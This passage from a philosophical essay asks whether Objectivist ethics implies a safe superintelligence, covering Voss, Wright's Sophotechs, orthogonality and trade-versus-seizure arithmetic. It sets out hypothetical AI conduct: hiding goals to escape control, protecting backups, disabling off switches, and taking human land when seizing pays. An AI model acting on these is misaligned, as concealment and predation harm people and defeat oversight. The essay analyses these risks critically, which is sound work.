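Rand did not think the goal could come from outside the agent. The Objective Standard's *Loving Life* (2010) sums up her position by calling moral actions selfish, "actions taken by an individual to promote his own life". In Voss's version, the ethics serves human lives, and the mind that works it out has no interest in living. By Rand's standards, this machine wouldn't have discovered its own values and would be more like her indestructible robot, put to work for somebody else.

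Voss's prediction could still make sense if an AGI learned Objectivism as a theory about human beings, much as a vet learns what is good for horses without wanting the same things for himself. But a crooked vet can use that knowledge to get one more race out of a lame horse, so the horse's safety depends on what the vet is trying to do. Voss assumes in his first step that the machine is trying to help people, and none of its reasoning contributes to that aim.

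Even a machine with the right goal might not become an Objectivist. Voss spoke of human flourishing "broadly speaking", without saying whether he meant each person's flourishing or the greatest total. An AGI that aimed at the total might conclude that taxing the rich to pay for hospitals would increase it. Rand would call that robbery, but her objection starts from each person's right to his own life, which isn't among Voss's premises. A utilitarian could accept Voss's first two steps and dispute the third.

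Voss told the host that communism had once sounded reasonable to him, since people with more ability could perhaps contribute more, but that it had turned out not to work. He accepted that an AGI wouldn't be omniscient either and would have to learn from history. This is a sensible way to treat ethics as a science, but it means that nobody can know in advance which principles the evidence will favour.

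Voss's most persuasive point was that people took so long to reject slavery partly because new conclusions are uncomfortable and partly because some of them benefited from it. A mind with nothing to gain would have had less trouble. We bar judges from cases in which they have a financial interest for much the same reason. But this reverses Rand's explanation of why a rational person is no threat, which was that he understands his own interests. Voss's machine is harmless because it has no interests of its own. He therefore doesn't need her thesis that rational interests never conflict, or any argument about the benefits of trade. He does need something to make the machine care about its ethical conclusions, since a judge with no stake in a case may also not care how it is decided.

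He might also be wrong that the machine has no stake, because continuing to operate would help it achieve almost any goal people gave it.

### Understanding pain without feeling it

Voss distinguished emotions that a mind needs to think well, such as surprise, confusion and boredom, from those that serve survival and reproduction, such as love, jealousy, hatred and lust. He saw no reason to build the second group into an AGI, because these emotions make people do stupid things. The machine would still recognise them in others, as a good psychologist can recognise a patient's distress without feeling it.

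The host replied that he could study pregnancy all his life and never know what it feels like. He worried about letting a machine with no experience of pain advise on governance, where people have to decide when a cause is worth killing for or whether to torture somebody for information. Voss said that an AGI could ask those who have had the experiences it lacks, as people do. The host then conceded that he could defend a woman's right to abortion without knowing what an abortion is like.

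Voss probably has the stronger argument about knowledge. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that it is agony and prescribe the right drug. The comparison with a psychologist helps Voss less, because a psychologist already wants the patient to get better. A con man can also be good at recognising distress he doesn't share, and he uses that skill to choose his victims.

*Robot Ethics*, a paper whose subtitle says that "Friendly AI" won't work, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same difference between people and machines. It recommends building artificial agents as social beings with a nature like ours and treating them as equals, so that they develop an ethics like ours, though it admits that this is no guarantee. Cruel people have human natures too, which is why Voss wanted to leave so much of that nature out. But if builders leave out love as well as hatred, they remove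 a common reason for helping people along with a common reason for hurting them, and the goal they give the machine has to provide the missing reason to help.

### The Sophotechs

The American writer John C. Wright imagined minds of this kind in his Golden Age novels (2002–2003). He is not Darryl Wright, the philosopher who has written on Rand's ethics. The novels' machine intelligences, the Sophotechs, are far more capable than people, and in the story their way of thinking keeps them from being wicked. In the comment on Dale's post, jimf followed Voss's interview with several passages about them from the last book, *The Golden Transcendence*.

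A Sophotech thinks quickly because it can take in a whole body of complex thought at once. But this also means that an error or ambiguity anywhere in that thought, however small, halts all of it, so a Sophotech can't hold a self-contradictory concept. It examines its idea of itself as strictly as any other idea, and has no survival instinct to override its judgement and no ability to make excuses. Phaethon, the hero, thinks that a childish mind can change its beliefs on one subject without changing the others. He doesn't see how a highly intelligent mind could do this, since all its knowledge forms a single system.

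Readers of Rand will find much of this familiar. She treated the refusal to know as the basic vice, and the Sophotechs are incapable of it. She also thought that reasoning takes deliberate effort, and Wright describes a Sophotech's existence as a continuous effort of this sort. The resemblance doesn't establish that he got the idea from her, since the Stoics had long before described a perfectly rational person who would also be perfectly good.

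Jimf offered the two quotations as evidence that Objectivism "permeates and distorts" naive discussion of AI. One developer and one novel are too little evidence for a claim about a whole movement. Jimf was answering someone who signed as "Utilitarian", who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously and dismissed Voss's "Objectivist silliness" in passing.

The Sophotechs also raise a difficulty for Rand's theory that her robot doesn't. Wright says their existence could be called life "only by analogy", but they have something to lose, because a contradiction stops their thinking. A follower of Rand might therefore accept that things can be good or bad for them. A Sophotech's good would then be whatever keeps its thoughts consistent, and that doesn't obviously include human welfare.

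### From consistency to goodness

The argument that a Sophotech can't be wicked needs the premise that wickedness always involves a contradiction. Rand came close to saying this about predators, who attack the producers they depend on. The premise is partly true of humans, since many people who do wrong make an exception for themselves that they would have trouble defending. But a mind that simply preferred bad outcomes would not contradict itself in this way, because it would not be making an exception for itself.

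Suppose a machine runs a hospital where a patient may recover, stay ill or die. The machine's preferences are consistent if they don't run in a circle, so if it prefers recovery to illness and illness to death, it must also prefer recovery to death. It can prefer either outcome in each of the three pairs, which gives eight combinations. Two of these run in a circle and the other six are consistent. In three of the consistent ones, the machine prefers the patient's death to recovery.

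Adding more outcomes doesn't help, because reversing a consistent ranking of any length produces another consistent ranking. Every benevolent ranking therefore has a malevolent counterpart that passes the same test, so the machine needs something besides consistency to choose between them.

Wright's machines are consistent in their beliefs as well as their aims, and consistent beliefs might do more to prevent cruelty. People have often justified cruelty with false beliefs, such as the belief that slaves were incapable of running their own lives. A mind that checked all its beliefs against each other might discard these, along with any cruelty that depended on them. But the machine that prefers dead patients doesn't need any false beliefs about them, and can know exactly how much they suffer and what their families will feel.

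A Sophotech that examined its own interests as strictly as it examines everything else might find no fact that makes them more important than anyone else's, and so lose any reason to be selfish. That would remove one motive for harming people without giving it a motive to help them, since a mind can treat everyone alike by caring about nobody. Impartiality would also be a strange conclusion for a follower of Rand, whose ethics begins with a special concern for one's own life.

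People have tried to settle the matter by looking at intelligent humans. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* observes that the ethics of scientists and inventors have been "all over the map", from the humanitarian Darwin to the amoral rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and the commercially belligerent Edison. It concludes that high intelligence in an artificial agent is no reason to presume it is moral, so we have to find out its goals. An admirer of the Sophotechs could answer that these men had instincts and made excuses like everyone else, and that a mind without such failings would behave better, but the hospital machine has none of them and can still prefer the patient dead.

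## What the argument implies for a machine

Rand wrote her ethics for human beings. Its implications for a machine depend on whether the machine has anything to lose and on what its makers built it to do.

### A machine with nothing at stake

An anonymous member of The Objective Standard's forum asked, in a post titled *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Different From Ayn Rand's Immortal Robot?*, whether worries about AI assume that the machine is alive, conscious and capable of thinking by choice. The answer seems to be no. On Rand's premises, a machine with nothing to gain or lose has no values, so it can't be cruel or kind. But her indestructible robot still moves and acts, and nothing in the example prevents it from damaging someone's property.

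Rand's theory allows for harm of this kind. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, she wrote that material objects have no value or disvalue in themselves and acquire it only in relation to a living being, mainly by serving or hindering people's goals. A flood, for example, isn't evil, but it is bad for the people who live beside the river. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong notes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. Better guidance makes the missile more likely to hit its target but doesn't give it a reason to spare anyone.

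An Objectivist might answer that a thing without values has no goals either, so it can't plan against anybody. Robert Tracinski (2024), in *This is why most dystopian versions of AI are fundamentally unconvincing*, an excerpt from his essay "Why the Robots Won't Eat Us", asks what the machines would want once they had taken over. He borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs the wall, because he has a fixed end and can change his path to reach it. Tracinski thinks AI is like the filings and, because it doesn't need any outcome, follows its algorithms into dead ends, as ChatGPT did when it invented references.

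James's test is good, but it shows only whether something keeps finding ways to the same result, not whether it needs that result. Armstrong uses nearly the same test to decide whether a machine has goals. For example, if a machine starts from very different positions and still ends up making ice cream, then making ice cream is one of its goals. A chess program passes this test, at least within chess, and it needs nothing. So a machine can have goals in James's sense without having values in Rand's, and those goals can make it dangerous if it is capable enough.

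### What Objectivists have said about AI risk

Objectivist commentators since 2023 have mostly treated AI as a tool and seen the danger in the people who use it or want to control it. In Capitalism Magazine (2023), George Reisman started from the description of a machine in *Atlas Shrugged* as "the frozen form of a living intelligence". He argued that intelligence belongs to living organisms, which learn about the world through their senses and change it with their bodies. Computers have no senses or limbs, so in his view they can affect the world only through the people who control them, and he said he would worry about AI after computers held their first organised demonstration for freedom from human control.

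A machine whose goals required escaping control would do better not to say so. Its lack of limbs is also little protection, because computers already steer missiles and send orders to suppliers without a person approving each step.

Tracinski gives a more philosophical reason. In *The AI Doomsday Cult* (2024), he traces much of the fear of superintelligence to representationalism, the theory that a mind deals with inner images or data rather than with the world. He argues that a chatbot full of internet text might plausibly be conscious if that theory were true, but not if consciousness requires direct contact with the world. He may be right about chatbots, but a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, as the missile is. He also attacks the movement behind many of these fears as altruistic and cult-like, which might explain why some people hold a belief but doesn't show that the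 belief is false.

The Ayn Rand Institute's *Threats to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a podcast episode, took a similar position. Its description says that AI differs in kind from human conceptual understanding, which makes a "singularity" unlikely. It calls the campaign to pause AI development irrational and fears of doomsday "arbitrary". In Objectivism, an arbitrary claim is one that nobody has supported with evidence, and a rational person dismisses it without weighing it. That charge is hard to sustain against Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that nobody chooses AI systems' goals in any detail, based on how developers train them. They may be wrong about where this leads, but showing that requires weighing their argument.

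In 2026 the Ayn Rand Institute returned to AI several times, usually to discuss politics. *Anthropic vs. Trump* covered the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its technology, and the moral questions facing people who create weapons. The next month, *Marketing AI Without Empowering Resentment* acknowledged that misuse raises special problems but listed the concern about inequality as invalid. In June, *From Sanders to the Trump White House* discussed a White House order blocking access to Anthropic's newest models, and its topics included "Fear-Mongering About Security."

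Another June episode, the Ayn Rand Institute's *The Pope's Screed Against Human Intelligence* (2026), replied to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The speakers thought he had asked valid questions but approached them backwards, from faith, and they called for a rational morality instead. They seem to have meant a morality for people. Unlike Voss, none of these commentators predicts that a machine will reason its way to Rand's ethics. Their position doesn't rely on that prediction either, because a tool with no ends of its own needs no ethics.

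### Living indefinitely and being indestructible

Some Objectivists have used Rand's robot to argue against life extension. If values depend on the possibility of death, they reason, people who abolished death would have nothing left to value. This argument is awkward for extropians who hoped never to die. Gennady Stolyarov, who had earlier tried to combine Objectivism with extropian ideas, answered it in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

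Stolyarov pointed out that living indefinitely differs from being indestructible. A person who didn't age could still die in a plane crash, and would have to keep choosing the treatments that held off ageing. Some animals have no fixed maximum lifespan. He asked whether rational beings descended from tortoises would lack a kind of value that human lives have, merely because they didn't grow old.

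Arithmetic supports Stolyarov. Suppose that Nora, the electrician, stops ageing and can die only in an accident, which has a one in 2,000 chance of killing her each year. She would live another 2,000 years on average, and would have an even chance of living nearly 1,400. A live wire that now threatens perhaps sixty years of her life would then threaten 2,000, so she would have more to lose. He adds that very long-lived people would also have to worry about ice ages and supervolcanoes, which most of us can leave to our descendants.

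Stolyarov also claims that a truly indestructible robot could have values if it were otherwise like a human being, since it could paint, play games and enjoy music without any thought of death. This seems right, but he has changed the example. Rand's robot "cannot be changed in any respect", so music couldn't please it, whereas Stolyarov's can be pleased or bored and therefore has something to gain. He hasn't refuted Rand's claim about her own robot, but he has shown that her example applies to almost nothing anyone could build or become, and that a being may have things to care about even when its survival is certain.

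Backup copies make the question harder for a program than for a person. If a fire destroys the computer the program runs on, somebody can start a copy elsewhere. Suppose five sites hold copies, and each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the disasters were independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year would be one in ten billion. They probably aren't independent, because a single war or court order could affect every site. A restored copy would also lack whatever the original had learned since the last backup.

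Philosophers disagree over whether such a copy would be the same individual or only a similar one. If it is the same, the machine has a stake in protecting its backups, and if it is only similar, each running copy can still come to an end, as Nora can. The machine is not Rand's robot on either view. The backups matter more to its neighbours, because destroying one copy as punishment may do the machine very little harm.

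### A machine that acts to keep running

When a machine stops for good, its metal remains, much as an organism's chemicals remain after it dies in Rand's argument. A hypothetical machine might find its own electricity and replace its worn parts, and would stop working if it failed to do so.

An Objectivist can insist that this machine still isn't alive. If so, it has no values, and people have the same reasons to be wary of it as of any other capable machine without values. But if it is alive in the sense that matters for ethics, Rand's rule that the ultimate value for any living entity is "its own life" applies to it. Electricity and spare parts are then good for the machine. Oxygen, which keeps Nora alive, is mildly bad for the machine because oxygen corrodes metal.

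Rand's standard of value, "man's life", doesn't apply to a machine, which isn't human, and she never argued that one kind of creature should live by another's needs. If the machine chose to go on existing and reasoned perfectly from her premises, it would conclude that it ought to keep itself running. Its makers would have built a rational egoist, and their safety would depend on whether its interests were compatible with theirs.

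Machines with quite different final goals might behave alike in some ways. Armstrong cites the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's idea that almost any agent can use more power, more intelligence and the ability to cooperate with agents "of similar ability". Armstrong adds that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose. Nora and Sam, who share the workshop, are of similar ability, but people and a very advanced machine might not be.

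### When trade pays and taking pays more

Max More expected even superintelligent beings to benefit from exchange, and economics gives him some support. The theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous, shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gains depend on how much of one good each party must give up to produce another.

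Suppose that in a day a machine can make 1,000 machine parts or repair 100 solar panels, while Nora can make one part or repair one panel. The machine is far better at both jobs, but it gives up ten parts for each panel it repairs, and Nora gives up only one. If the machine gave Nora five parts to repair a panel, both would be better off, even if neither was kind. The machine would have five more parts than if it had repaired the panel itself, and Nora would have four more than she could have made in that time.

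But suppose the machine could instead take Nora's land and use it for equipment that would make an extra 50 parts a day, and that driving her off would use up 1,000 parts. As with the human thief, seizing is more profitable than trading when the gain (G) exceeds the lost trade (T) plus the chance of punishment times its cost (p × C). Over the next thousand days, G is 50,000 minus the 1,000 used to drive her off, or 49,000 parts. T is 5,000. Say that the machine, if punished, would lose all the parts it could make in that time, a million, but that people are so weak compared with it that the chance is only 1%. The lost trade and expected punishment then total 5,000 plus 10,000, or 15,000 parts. Although trade with Nora is profitable, the machine would end up with 34,000 more parts by taking her land.

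The machine could rent the land instead, and Nora might gladly accept 40 parts a day. But taking the land would save that rent, which comes to 39,000 parts after subtracting what the machine uses to drive her off, well above 15,000. Her neighbours could refuse to trade with a thief. If nine of them did, and each traded as much as Nora, the lost trade would rise to 50,000 parts, more than the machine would gain by taking her land alone. But it could take the neighbours' land too, gaining 490,000 parts and still losing only 50,000 in trade.

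These figures are invented, and different figures would give a different answer. They show only that profitable trade doesn't guarantee safety. Comparative advantage compares trading with working alone and assumes that each side keeps what it owns, so it can't show that trading is better than taking. Rand's argument that a robber lives off the minds of producers and damages them doesn't show this either, because this machine can do the thinking and producing itself.

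More's side has a better reply if there are many machines. A machine that could ignore Nora might not be able to ignore a thousand others as capable as itself. Those machines would need property rules to avoid fighting one another, and they might see a machine willing to rob people as a threat to them too. If they would shut a thief down, then in this example taking Nora's land stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment passes 4.4%, which even fairly lax policing would achieve. Backups would weaken the deterrent. If surviving copies limited the thief's loss to 100,000 parts, the chance of punishment would have to pass 44% to deter it.

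The law might not protect people at all. Farmers who would never steal from one another still clear woodland without compensating the foxes. Machines could likewise respect each other's property and divide up everyone else's. They might still prefer a rule with no exceptions, because weaker machines would have reason to oppose any rule that left the weak unprotected. That gives people some hope, but machines are easy to tell apart from people, so a weak machine could feel safe under a rule that protected only machines. If people were safe under such a law, it would be because the machines kept one another in check, as human police and courts do for Nora and Sam, and not because each machine was rational.

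### A machine with human life as its goal

Designers could try to avoid this problem by giving the machine no interests of its own. An article in Scientific American proposes that a machine's purpose should be to realise human values as fully as possible, with no innate desire to protect itself. The machine would start out uncertain what those values were and learn about them by observing people's choices. This design is meant to remove the strong incentive a robot might otherwise have to disable its off switch. If someone reached for the switch, the machine would have evidence that it may be doing something that person doesn't want.

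This design may well be safer than a machine that acts to preserve itself. But its concern for human values comes from its designers. The machine reasons about what people value and how to achieve it, and the same reasoning would work just as well in a machine built to realise a single dictator's values.

Rand would have objected to learning values from people's choices, since people choose heroin and stolen gold. The designers could use human life as the standard instead, but they would have to decide what they meant by it. A machine told to keep Nora alive as long as possible might end her career by never letting her near a live wire again.

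Rand's theory contains an answer to this machine. She thought people can't benefit from a good forced on them against their judgement, and compared the attempt to giving a man a picture gallery and cutting out his eyes. A machine could learn this as a fact about human beings, much as Voss expected, but it would act on it and leave Nora alone only if its makers had given it the goal that her life should go well and not merely last.

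Tracinski argues that the project is contradictory because people want a human-style intelligence to do their work, but he thinks such an intelligence would have to be an independent consciousness with its own motivation. Why, then, would it take their orders? This is a good question about a machine that lives for itself. It is less of a problem for a machine whose only aim is to help people, since it would follow their instructions when that helped them. Tracinski might reply that nothing so selfless could really think, but the machine only needs to be good at the work, whether or not that counts as thinking.

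### The orthogonality thesis

The three machines have different goals, and nothing so far suggests that making any of them more intelligent would change its goal into one of the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, a final goal being one that the agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the term compares intelligence and goals to north and east on a map, where how far north a town is doesn't determine how far east it is.

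Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal was to become much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't function. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any other goal. The thesis doesn't imply that machines will be hostile, since benevolence is one of the possible goals. Armstrong takes no position on whether moral truths exist.

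One argument for the thesis uses a standard model of a rational agent. The agent scores possible outcomes with a formula called a utility function and chooses the action with the highest expected score. A designer can replace a utility function that rewards healthy patients with one that rewards ice cream without changing how the agent plans. Many AI systems have no separate utility function, so Armstrong also considers what denying the thesis would imply. There would have to be some goal that no efficient agent could have. A society that tried for a million years to build an agent with that goal, under threat of destruction, would have to fail, and it couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself either. This is hard to believe, because people pursue pointless goals competently when they are paid to.

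If "more rational" means "more intelligent", the thesis denies the last step in the argument from Rand's ethics to a benign machine, which is that a more rational mind will have the right values and harm nobody. It doesn't affect her claims about human beings, so someone could accept her entire ethics for people and still think that a superintelligence might have any goal.

Some writers have defended that final step with other arguments. Armstrong mentions A. Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all others. This is close to Rand's argument from a person's own rights to the rights of others, and it seems to have the same weakness.

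### Clever but not rational

A follower of Rand can grant all this and say that it has nothing to do with rationality. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word for what he means by intelligence, which is success at reaching goals in a wide range of situations. For Rand, rationality also covers which goals a person has. She could call a machine clever but not rational if it converted the universe into polyhedra without evaluating whether they were worth having. Ordinary speech supports her to some extent, since we would call a miser irrational if he froze to death rather than spend his savings, however carefully he kept his accounts.

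The answer preserves the claim that rational minds are benign, but leaves it of little use for predicting how machines will behave as they become more capable. If a machine can surpass every human scientist and general without becoming rational in Rand's sense, then nobody can judge from its abilities whether it is safe. Its builders would still have to find out what its goals were.

Rand's theory also may not allow her followers to call the polyhedra machine irrational. Her "ought" applies only to beings that have chosen to live. A machine with no life hasn't made that choice, so it isn't breaking any rule that applies to it. To condemn its goal, an Objectivist would need a standard that binds every mind, even one with nothing at stake, and Rand rejected such standards as appeals to intrinsic value.

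The machine that acts to keep itself running is the opposite case. It has something to lose, and it may reason from its own existence without evasion. It seems to be fully rational by Rand's standard, yet it is the machine that drives Nora off her land. An Objectivist could say that a truly rational machine would see that predation is never in its interest, but this again assumes the harmony of interests, which Rand argued for only among people who need one another as traders.

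The conduct of existing AI systems can't settle what an ideally rational mind would do, because companies shape that conduct through training. If a more capable system behaved worse, a follower of Rand could fairly attribute its misconduct to training rather than to reason, but perfect behavior could be attributed to training just as fairly.
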